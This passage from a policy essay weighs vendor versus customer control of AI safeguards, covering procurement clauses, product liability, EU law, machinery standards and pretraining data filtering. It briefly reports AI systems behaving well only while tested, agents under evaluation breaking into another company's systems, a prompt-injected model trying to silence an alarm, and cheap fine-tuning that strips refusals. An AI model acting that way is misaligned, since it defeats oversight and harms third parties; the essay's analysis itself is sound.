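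A good deal therefore depends on where the model runs. Cloud hosting makes autonomous weapons harder to build, because a drone that loses its connection also loses the model. OpenAI goes further and claims that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment, which seems too strong. A model in a data centre could in principle control a weapon over a dependable link, though jamming and delay would make this a poor choice in many battles.

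OpenAI also expects the arrangement to let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Its classifiers could detect a request to match thousands of names with locations, but they might not show whether the names belong to Americans, where the data came from or what an analyst did with the answer. Cleared staff could find out some of this if the department lets them see enough. The arrangement gives OpenAI far more ways to check how its models are used than Anthropic had, but the evidence for how well it works is OpenAI's own description, written to defend the deal the week it was signed.

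### The case for the customer

A customer can reply that the vendor knows the model but not the job it will be used for. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a general version of this argument in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They think it makes little sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how someone will use it. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks people into opening a harmful link. The message may be an ordinary work email about a deadline, and the harm is in the linked web page, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write any such email would also have to refuse many honest ones.

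The dosing system has the same difficulty. An unusually high dose of chlorine may be appropriate after a flood has contaminated the reservoir but wrong on an ordinary day. The engineer at the treatment plant knows which situation applies, while a filter at the vendor's office can detect only that the dose is high.

This supports customer control only up to a point. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model. For phishing, they suggest defences such as email scanners, which protect the recipient whatever the sender or the model's developer does. Context also matters more for some requests than for others. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so a refusal inside the model makes sense even though it will sometimes frustrate a legitimate researcher. Customers may also know their setting well but have a reason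 to misdescribe it.

The customer may also answer to someone the vendor doesn't. A hospital has a regulator, and a ministry has a legislature and voters, but voters can't remove a vendor's policy team. The America First Policy Institute made this argument the core of its case for the Pentagon. The argument is strong when the public can see how the ministry uses the system, much weaker when the programme is secret, and weaker still for a private employer whose applicants never learn why its hiring tool rejected them.

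Continuity matters to nearly all customers, whatever they think about democracy. The water company must treat water every day, including the day its vendor goes bankrupt, changes its policy or replaces a model the engineers had learned to work with. If the vendor has a veto, the company has to plan for the vendor using it. A military customer may reasonably prefer a less capable model that it can count on.

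### How a customer takes control

A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for a clause that permits any lawful use, in place of the vendor's list of prohibited uses. The law is public and courts can interpret it, but the contract would then allow any harmful use the law doesn't address. A vendor that still hosts the model could also block a lawful request, although doing so would breach the contract.

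Static deployment removes that possibility, but the customer loses automatic repairs and the comparison of its sensor faults with those at the other 199 waterworks.

A customer using an open-weight model may need no continuing relationship with the developer. Nobody can recall the copy the customer has downloaded, and the customer's engineers can retrain it, including training it not to refuse requests. Anyone else who downloads the model can do the same. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a better version, but can't make anyone install it and may not know who is running the old one.

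### What became of the federal clause

The US government tried to write customer control into its ordinary purchasing rules. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for federal agencies, released a draft AI clause on 6 March 2026, three days after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Burr & Forman, placed the clause in the aftermath of the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". But the clause is dated February, so GSA had probably begun work on it before the final break.

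GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The draft barred the system from refusing to produce an output because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company behind the model, but exempted vendors from having to retrain a model or alter its weights.

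Those two sentences are hard to apply together. A vendor could comply by switching off a separate filter. But if it had trained the model to refuse certain requests, the model would keep refusing them, and the draft left unclear whether this broke the rule. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objected that "discretionary policies" was undefined, and that protections built in through training are hard to separate from the rest of a model.

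GSA published a second draft on 17 June. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that this draft removed the term that barred refusals. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that it also removed the "any lawful" purpose provision. The contractors' trade association PSC (2026) welcomed what it called a narrower licence, so the draft may still have granted some rights.

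The final clause followed on 28 September and took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its published regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Neither FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* nor MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* lists a ban on refusals or an any-lawful-purpose licence among the clause's terms. Both provisions therefore seem to have stayed out, although it is the official text, RGO-2026-01, that binds contractors.

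| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful government purpose | Licence covers it | Dropped in June; no reported return |
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Barred | Dropped in June; no reported return |
| Conflict with the vendor's own terms | GSA's clause prevails | GSA's clause prevails |
| Change that weakens guardrails | Vendor gives notice within 7 days | Vendor gives notice within 7 days |
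| Testing | Government may run its own benchmarks | Government may run its own assessments |
| Suspension by the government | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Human oversight | Vendor supplies the means | Vendor supplies "commercially reasonable" means |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors maximise use of US systems |
| Political content | "Unbiased AI Principles" | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |

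Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that GSA's clause still overrides contractors' commercial agreements, despite industry complaints. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, also from Wiley, adds that this includes terms of service and conflicting contractor policies. But this priority matters only where two terms conflict. If the final clause no longer mentions permitted purposes, a usage policy that prohibits mass surveillance probably doesn't conflict with it.

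An agency could still negotiate for the right to any lawful use in a particular contract. Hegseth's January order, which covers the Pentagon's own AI contracts, is also separate from GSA's clause. Vendors regained some control over use in general federal purchasing, but not at the Pentagon.

Other surviving terms let the customer supervise the vendor. The seven-day notice informs an agency of weaker guardrails, which is useful because a customer may want more safety than its vendor supplies. The notice can arrive after the change, though, so an agency might run a weakened model for several days before hearing of it. According to MeriTalk, systems that work in several steps must also make available a summary of the steps they record. The summary need not explain the model's internal reasoning, so it would show an investigator which documents the system consulted, but perhaps not why it reached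 a bad conclusion.

The data rules make it harder for a vendor to supervise the customer. GSA's March draft allowed vendor staff to view government data only where strictly necessary to supply the system or respond to an incident, and it required a log of all such access, which the government could see. A vendor that suspected an agency of misuse would therefore have had to investigate in that agency's view. The final clause allows access for purposes such as security and maintenance. According to FedScoop, it does so "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, which may not cover checking whether the customer follows a usage policy.

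Another company often stands between the agency and the model's developer. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a contractor who builds a product around someone else's model may have to meet the requirements without controlling the model. The contractor relies on the developer to report changes and incidents. If the model is open-weight, the contractor may have no agreement with the developer and so no way to require those reports. PSC had complained in August that the duties the draft passed on to open-weight developers were unworkable. GSA later relaxed some rules on foreign control for fully open models, whose weights, code and training data are all public, but not for models that publish only their weights.

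### If the controlling party changes its mind

Job applicants, people under surveillance and the water company's neighbours have no say in any of these contracts. The most important question for them is what happens to the safeguard if the party in control, whether vendor or customer, no longer wants it.

A vendor with full discretion over its safety stack can weaken it. The contract language that OpenAI published restricts what the department may do but doesn't oblige OpenAI to run any particular classifier. OpenAI has publicly committed not to deploy without guardrails and would lose some trust if it broke that commitment, but vendors have weakened public commitments before. OpenAI can also end the contract if the department breaks its terms, but it isn't required to, so an outsider who learned of a violation could only ask OpenAI to act.

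The customer might object if the vendor relaxed a filter, but only if the customer wanted the filter. In the water company example, the customer that dropped the engineer's review had no reason to complain that the vendor was checking less strictly. Notifying the customer therefore does very little to protect third parties unless the customer shares their interests.

Giving control to the customer has a similar weakness. Under an any-lawful-use clause, third parties rely on the law for protection, and a government customer may be able to change part of it. For example, some of OpenAI's limits refer to department policy, which the department writes. If OpenAI is right that its contract freezes the current rules, that danger is smaller, but most any-lawful-use clauses need not include such a freeze. A private customer cannot change the law, but it can stop doing anything the law doesn't require,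 which often includes human review.

Agencies can also use their new rights for other purposes. The final GSA clause lets the government test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend it at any time. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could use that phrase against content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version was much less harmful than earlier ones, but warned that an administration with a political agenda could interpret even the duty of accuracy broadly. A vendor that wanted to keep its contract might then change its model for every customer, including those with no connection to the government.

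Vendor and customer control differ most in how many deployments one decision can affect. A hosting vendor can remove a safeguard for all its customers at once, while a customer with a static deployment can remove it only for itself. But a vendor with thousands of customers has more outsiders watching it, and a change in behaviour that affects every customer is hard to hide. If one customer quietly stops reviewing its system's output, outsiders may never find out. Vendor control is therefore better for misuse that follows the same pattern everywhere, such as attempts to get help with a chemical weapon. The customer can better judge harms that depend on local conditions, such as an unsafe chlorine dose, though someone should be watching the customer.

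Requiring both the vendor and the customer to approve any change to a safeguard would stop either from removing it alone, but it wouldn't help if both wanted it removed. OpenAI and the Pentagon tightened the surveillance limits in their agreement within three days of reaching it. They could loosen those limits just as quickly, without asking anyone who might come under surveillance.

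## The view that law should bind both parties

Vendor and customer can loosen a safeguard whenever both want to, because the people it protects have no part in their agreement. The law can give those people the right to sue. In 1916 New York's highest court let Donald MacPherson sue Buick after a wheel on his car collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick. In 1969 the Supreme Court of California let bystanders sue the makers of defective products without proving carelessness. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, because a buyer can inspect a car before choosing it.

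A vendor and its customer can agree which of them will bear the cost of an injured person's claim, but they cannot cancel the claim itself. US courts generally don't let the seller of a new product use a disclaimer to defeat a claim for personal injury, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive has a similar rule. If an AI dosing system contaminated a town's water, residents could sue whatever the contract said about an engineer's review.

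Courts can also fill some of the gaps that Hart found in contracts. After an accident, a judge or jury can decide whether a thirty-second glance was a reasonable review. Because the parties know this in advance, they have some reason to be careful in situations their contract never mentions.

Liability also changes the earlier calculation. If the customer had to pay for outsiders' losses as well as its own, its share of the loss would rise from 30% to 90%. Dropping the review would then save it $60,000 a year but cost it $90,000 in expected losses, so it would keep the engineer at work.

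### When the customer ignores the instructions

A vendor facing such a claim often replies that the customer misused the system. Product law limits this defence because a careful designer can predict some misuse.

The best-known US statement of the rule is section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of case law by the American Law Institute. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. An inadequate warning is a separate defect. According to the official commentary, a good warning doesn't excuse a design that could reasonably have been safer, since users may never see the warning or be distracted when it matters.

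The Supreme Court of Texas applied this rule the same year, in a case about a mechanic who was injured when a 16-inch tyre exploded as he mounted it on a 16.5-inch wheel. He had ignored a label on the tyre that warned against this and showed a worker thrown into the air by an explosion. The court still upheld his compensation, because a safer design was available and competitors already used it. More recently, a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a crash in which the driver had looked away from the road.

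An engineer who must review 300 dosing changes a day will predictably approve some in batches. A jury could ask whether the vendor should have limited how far the dose could change without a separate check. If such a limit was cheap and would have prevented the accident, an instruction in the manual to review changes carefully would probably not protect the vendor from liability. But the injured person normally has to show that the better design existed. That is feasible for a limit on chlorine, but much harder if the claim is that the vendor should have trained a large model differently.

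US courts do not have to follow the Restatement, which defines a product mainly as a physical object. Whether AI software counts as a product is unsettled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over the design of the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed, but that was an early ruling in a single case.

### How EU law divides the duties

Three EU laws impose most of the relevant obligations. The AI Act regulates high-risk systems, which include hiring tools and safety components in the water supply. The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. The Cyber Resilience Act requires security support for software and connected devices.

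The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and water supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices.

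| What goes wrong | Rule | Who must act | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer misuses the system in a predictable way | AI Act, Article 9 | Vendor | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Customer gives it a new, riskier purpose | AI Act, Article 25 | Customer, with the vendor's help | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Customer stops supervising it | AI Act, Article 26 | Customer | December 2027 or August 2028 |
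| Faults appear after the sale | AI Act, Article 72 | Vendor | In practice, probably the same dates |
| A missing safety update injures someone | Product Liability Directive | Vendor | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Vendor stops repairing security flaws | Cyber Resilience Act | Vendor | 11 December 2027 |

Under the current rule on misuse, given on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a vendor must assess its system's risks in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It should first reduce those risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for what remains, and give the customer information and sometimes training. This order is close to the Restatement's preference for safer design over warnings.

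The Act is less clear about what a vendor must do once it has found a likely misuse. One paragraph requires measures only against risks from intended use, while another extends the duty of safer design to misuse. *Recital 65*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that a vendor need not give the system extra training specifically to address foreseeable misuse. The dosing system's vendor might therefore have to cap the chlorine dose but not retrain the model.

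The Omnibus is stricter about one kind of misuse. It bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Even a vendor that never intended this is in breach if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must also account for users who bypass them without significant technical changes. The customer is in breach only if it uses the system for that purpose.

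Article 25 covers customers that change a system's purpose. If an employer sets an ordinary office chatbot to rank job applicants, the employer becomes the "provider" under the Act and takes over the vendor's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the original vendor must still supply technical documentation, access for testing and a list of the ways the system is known to fail.

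But the vendor owes none of this help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in a usage policy may be enough, and nearly every vendor has a reason to write it. An employer that ignores the sentence takes on the full duties without access to what the vendor knows about how the model fails. This leaves applicants less protected, even though they never agreed to the vendor's terms.

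An engineer who skims has not changed the system's purpose, so the European Commission's *Article 26* applies instead. It requires customers to follow the vendor's instructions and give oversight to people with enough competence, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and stop using it if following the instructions may create certain risks. If the instructions tell the engineer to compare each change with the sensor readings, skipping that step could therefore break the law as well as the contract. A cynical vendor could exploit this by writing instructions that nobody has time to follow and blaming the customer later.

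Article 72 requires the vendor to keep monitoring how a high-risk system performs after the sale. The dosing system's vendor could not lawfully abandon all monitoring just because rivals had stopped offering it, though it could choose a cheaper method, such as relying on customer reports. The Omnibus removed the plan for a compulsory monitoring template and instead requires the European Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

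Breaking these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Regulators can impose a fine before anyone is hurt, whereas a damages claim requires harm.

The grace period for older systems may discourage vendors from improving them. If a vendor lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant change to the design makes all the duties apply. A vendor that adds a major safeguard to an old product may therefore face large compliance costs, which it could avoid by leaving the product unchanged.

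### Updates that never come

The Product Liability Directive puts some pressure on vendors to keep updating old products. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Ordinarily a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. That defence fails if the defect comes from a missing safety update and the manufacturer still controlled the product. Being able to supply updates can be enough to count as control. The manufacturer isn't responsible if the customer refuses to install an update.

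Under the Directive, a vendor also cannot reduce what it owes an injured person by showing that someone else was careless too. If a defective dosing system and a water company's careless engineer together poisoned a resident, the vendor could be liable for the whole injury and would then have to recover a share from the company.

But the Directive only makes the vendor pay if the lack of an update injures someone. It doesn't require updates, and a vendor could limit its liability by giving up the ability to supply them. The Cyber Resilience Act partly prevents this by requiring manufacturers to deal with security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. This requirement doesn't cover a model that misreads a faulty sensor, since that isn't a security flaw in the Act's sense, and the Act mostly excludes services that run entirely on the vendor's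 computers.

The job applicants gain little from either law. The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data, but not a lost chance of a job, so the applicants would have to rely on discrimination law. In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue both vendors and users of AI for careless conduct.

### When the AI acted by itself

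Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, neither a vendor nor a customer can defend itself by arguing that the AI took the harmful action autonomously. The law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI.

Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that somebody else shares the blame or that the harm was unforeseeable. The last defence may become more important as systems act more independently. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, point out that legal responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine normally depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions somebody took. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system can be explained. A company that cannot blame the AI could therefore still argue that no reasonable company would have expected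 what the AI did.

### Who spends on safety in a market

Legal rules influence safety partly by changing what accidents cost each firm. The model that Tsoy built shows how the money might then move between a vendor and its competing customers. The vendor collects n units of safety data to train the model, and each customer adds k units of its own. A customer's cost for each unit of output is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

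Here a is the cost that would remain after perfect safety training, and b is the accident cost, from fines or lost reputation, that training could remove. A larger β means training reduces accidents faster. The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the vendor's data because it is less relevant to each customer's work than the customer's own data. The vendor bears no liability, so it gains from safety only through higher fees.

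In equilibrium, each customer aims for a total level of safety, k_m, and makes up whatever the vendor leaves short:

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

A measures how strongly the customer's profit depends on its costs, and λ is the price of a unit of the customer's data. With invented values of β = 1 and bA/λ = 100, the target is 10. The customer adds 6 if the vendor's data is worth 4 to it, and 3 if that data is worth 7. Total safety stays at 10 until the vendor alone supplies more than 10. Making preventable accidents four times as costly would double the target to 20.

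The vendor is often the more efficient investor, because one round of training benefits every customer. With enough customers, it may invest so much that they add no safety data of their own. Its fees fall short of the full benefit by an amount that depends on the bargain. Suppose the vendor charges a subscription, bargaining gives it half the gain from each deal, ρ is one half and customers are still adding data. The vendor then collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the profit of the whole industry. Charging by use reduces its investment further.

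The customers spend extra because each is partly trying to win business from the others. This doesn't mean they spend more than is best for society, because the profit benchmark leaves out harm to the public, as does the paper's main welfare measure.

A moderate legal minimum for the vendor alone would move spending from the customers to the vendor without raising total safety. It can still save money, since one company's work replaces that of many. Total safety rises only if the law sets a standard above what customers would choose anyway, such as a minimum for the finished system. If the standard is too strict, customers may stop using the AI or the vendor may leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which would need effective audits. In an earlier model by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, with one vendor and one customer, weak regulation could reduce safety.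 Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of competition and bargaining. The predicted effect of weak regulation thus depends on modelling choices that nobody has yet tested on real AI contracts.

When a vendor becomes liable, the effect on safety spending depends on who bore the losses before. If the law only divides existing accident costs differently between vendor and customer, the vendor raises its fee and safety spending stays the same. If the law makes the firms pay for losses that outsiders now bear, safety spending generally rises, unless most of those losses are impossible to prevent. Lawmakers should therefore worry more about making the firms pay for outsiders' losses than about how the firms divide them. This assumes that vendor and customer can bargain over the customer's safety spending as well as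 the fee. Many vendors cannot see whether a customer's engineers are reviewing carefully, so in practice the division may also affect safety spending.

### Where liability runs out

Liability deters a company only up to what it can pay. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that cannot cover the harm it might cause has too little reason to take care or to buy insurance against losses it would never pay.

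In the water example, dropping the review adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of an accident. A customer with only $5 million can't pay more than that, however much a court awards, so it would expect to lose at most $50,000 a year from dropping the review, less than the $60,000 it would save. The vendor would need more than $1.5 million at stake to keep its monitoring, and many AI start-ups may not have that much left after a disaster. Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer checks how careful its client is.

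Indemnities can also undo part of what liability achieves. Suppose the customer is liable for outsiders' losses, but the vendor has promised to reimburse it. The resident still gets paid. The vendor's share rises to 70%, so it keeps the monitoring, but the customer's share falls back to 30%, so it drops the engineer's review. If the vendor could observe the review, it would prevent that by making careful review a condition of reimbursement.

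Some victims never learn what harmed them. If outsiders win compensation in fewer than half of the accidents, dropping the review is again cheaper, even for a customer that can pay in full. Damages that exceed the loss could make up for the uncompensated accidents, but only if courts know roughly how many there are. AI makes proof harder, because several firms may have contributed to a fault and, as Reed and colleagues note, a model's own explanation of its decision may be false. The EU Directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and sometimes presume a defect when a case is too technical to prove. But the AI Act requires customers to keep a system's logs for only six months as a general minimum, while an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the harm, its cause and who is liable. Customers could therefore lawfully delete the evidence before the person sues.

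Governments are hard to hold liable even when the victim knows what happened. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. It also lets each member state decide how far public bodies can be fined, and it doesn't require police forces to share sensitive operational data with the vendor. In the United States, people can sue the federal government for some careless acts but generally not for policy judgements.

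The law may also protect a government's supplier. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine pilot who drowned after a crash sued the helicopter's manufacturer over an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The US Supreme Court held that a military supplier isn't liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew of. A general-purpose AI model may not meet these conditions. But if the Pentagon specified in detail how a vendor should remove a safeguard, the vendor could try to use this defence against people harmed as a result. An any-lawful-use clause might then leave those people with nobody to sue.

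The largest harms exceed any company's assets, and in the worst cases nobody would be left to bring a claim. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed awarding punitive damages in smaller cases where a company's conduct also risked a catastrophe, so that the company pays for the risk while it still can. This depends on smaller accidents happening first and on courts estimating a danger that experts dispute. Shavell argued in an earlier paper that regulating safety directly works better than liability when companies cannot pay or are likely to avoid being sued. Both problems are severe here, which strengthens the case for duties like those in the AI Act.

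### Is AI enough like a product?

Those duties mostly come from product safety law. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) argues that such law is inadequate for advanced AI. A company usually builds a product, tests it and releases it if it passes. Korzekwa objects that nobody can yet test a finished AI system reliably, because it may behave well only during the test. In one simulation of evolution, a researcher tried to remove organisms that reproduced faster than their parents by testing each mutant in a separate environment. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing while it lasted.

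Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe an AI agent that ran a vending machine. After Anthropic improved it, the agent did much better in the company's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. They argue that the AI Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that companies' roles are clear, and that neither assumption fits agents well.

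Liability partly answers this objection, because it doesn't require a regulator to certify in advance that a system is safe. The vendor pays if the system turns out to be defective, even if it passed every test. Monitoring after the sale and liability for missing updates also help when products change or are used in new conditions. Korzekwa accepts that product rules may be useful alongside other measures, and they seem well suited to a dosing error or a biased hiring tool.

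They are less able to answer Korzekwa's other objection, that advanced AI can do serious harm before anyone sells it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents still under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Product Liability Directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service, so it probably would not cover a system still being tested. A victim would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, and a rule meant to prevent such an incident would have to apply while the developer was still building and testing the model.

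## The view that safeguards should work without either party's cooperation

Courts and regulators can give a vendor or customer reasons to keep a safeguard, but somebody still has to act on those reasons. Another approach is to design the system so that the safeguard keeps working even if neither party acts. Machinery engineers have long preferred this approach, and their main international standard, ISO 12100, ranks protective measures in order of preference.

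### Remove, guard, warn

Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), a national edition identical to the 2010 international text, gives designers three steps. They must first try to remove the hazard or reduce the risk through the machine's design, for example by making a gap too narrow for a hand to enter. If that isn't practicable or isn't enough, they add guards and other protective devices. Finally, they use warnings and instructions for any remaining risk, but these can't replace the earlier steps.

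The standard justifies this order on the grounds that protection built into the machine is likely to keep working, whereas even well-designed guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions.

Each step down the list also makes the safeguard depend on more people. A gap too narrow for a hand requires no one's cooperation. A guard works only if someone leaves it in place and repairs it, and a warning works only if every operator heeds it on every shift. By this standard, a usage policy counts as a warning, and so does an instruction to review each change in the chlorine dose.

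The comparison with machinery has limits. A sharp edge rarely helps a machine do its job, so it can be removed with little loss, but an AI model's dangerous abilities may be the ones the customer is paying for. Machines also tend to behave the same way from year to year, while an AI system's behaviour can change, which is partly why ISO is revising the standard. The draft, *Safety of machinery* (2025), adds the evolving behaviour of AI to the guidance on identifying hazards and moves the rules on control systems from the chapter on inherently safe design to the one on safeguarding. ISO expects to publish the revision in April 2027. Under its classification, a chlorine limit written in software would be a guard, no matter how deep in the program it is.

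### What happened with the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). An earlier model, the Therac-20, also had a computer, but independent circuits monitored its electron beam, and mechanical interlocks stopped it from operating in an unsafe state. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that AECL chose not to duplicate all of this hardware and relied on software instead. It adds that this choice was becoming common because companies either decided that hardware interlocks weren't worth the expense or put more faith in software.

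AECL installed eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines in the United States and Canada. In six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, patients received massive overdoses, and some died. Software faults played an important part. The earlier Therac-20's software had related faults, but nobody had noticed them because its hardware interlocks had prevented injuries.

AECL's confidence seems to have been sincere. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without explaining why. In February 1986 the company told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible. It repeated this after an overdose in Tyler, Texas, the next month and suggested that the hospital might have an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four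 days later the machine overdosed another patient.

A working interlock could have protected that patient even if no one at AECL believed the hospital. A Canadian regulator had asked for more hardware interlocks in November 1985, and AECL added hardware safeguards after the 1987 recall.

Leveson and Turner warn against attributing any accident to a single cause, and AECL's testing, documentation and handling of complaints were all poor. The interlocks might not have prevented all six overdoses. The case is still unusually good evidence because similar mistakes hurt people on the Therac-25 but not on the Therac-20. Three decades later, Leveson wrote in a retrospective, *The Therac-25*, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Such a backup may fail along with the software it is supposed to back up.

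### Withholding tools and authority

For an AI system, the nearest thing to removing a hazard is withholding tools and permissions its task doesn't need. The water company's dosing system has to read sensors and set a pump, but it doesn't need email, internet access or permission to change the alarms.

The company can give the system its own account at the treatment works, with permission only to read the sensors and send dose commands. If the model makes a mistake, or somebody tricks it with a false instruction, it may try to silence an alarm. The attempt fails because the account lacks permission, whether or not an engineer is watching.

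Physical equipment can limit authority more firmly. Suppose the works treats 10 million litres a day and normally adds 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, or 10 kilograms a day. A pump that can deliver at most 40 kilograms a day can't raise the day's average above 4 milligrams per litre, whatever command the software sends. But if the flow fell to a quarter of normal, the same pump could raise the concentration to 16 milligrams per litre, so the works would also need a device that slows the pump when the flow drops.

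A model's permissions are easier to change than a pump. An administrator who finds it tedious to adjust alarms by hand can quickly give the model permission to adjust them. Limiting a model's authority also doesn't help much when the task itself does the harm. A hiring tool needs the authority to rank applicants, and it may rank them unfairly.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer usually trains a model on nearly all available data, then teaches it to refuse dangerous requests or suppresses what it has learned. Anyone who has the model's weights can generally reverse this with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). If the model never learned the dangerous material, a later user can recover less of it.

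*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on knowledge related to biological weapons, using facts harmless enough to study openly. A program searched every training document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Over 90% of the training documents passed this search and stayed in the training data.

The team tried two ways of handling the rest. The stricter version dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. In the other version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the final stage and restored those that seemed harmless, which reduced the share removed from that stage to 5%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

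The team then trained several models from scratch, with and without filtering. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Someone who always picks the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test scores 46%, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also used a harder test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test. Their knowledge of unrelated subjects showed no decline.

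The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the subject that had been filtered out. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with protection added after training.

The team also tested harmless fine-tuning, which is closer to the problem of incentive drift. They trained the models on Wikipedia text to imitate customers, who often adapt a model to their own documents. The filtered models showed no more dangerous knowledge than before, but the same training quickly weakened circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. A customer could therefore destroy that kind of safeguard by accident.

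Filtering failed when the models were given the missing knowledge at the time of use. The team prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was included with the question. A customer could therefore undo much of the filter's effect by connecting the model to a search tool or a library of papers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with such a tool could look up the answer without the model. That is a fair reply for single facts, but it is less convincing if the model combines a hundred papers into a plan. Circuit breaking helped against supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

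Filtering also works against only some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues think it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing abuse or going along with harmful requests. Filtering could not have enforced either of Anthropic's limits for the Pentagon, because a model needs no rare scientific facts to match names with addresses.

### How much filtering costs to undo

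The protection looks weaker when measured by the cost of removing it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable text to train on. Obtaining that text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the datasets and tests they relied on, which were harmless stand-ins, cost over $200,000 to make.

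Developers usually release models that predict the structure and properties of proteins with open weights, and a malicious user might use one to help design a pathogen. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, on data that excluded viral proteins. This made the models worse on viral proteins, with little effect on others, and the drop in performance was larger in larger models. But when the team fine-tuned the largest model on the missing proteins, its performance on them recovered, and the computing cost at most about $80.

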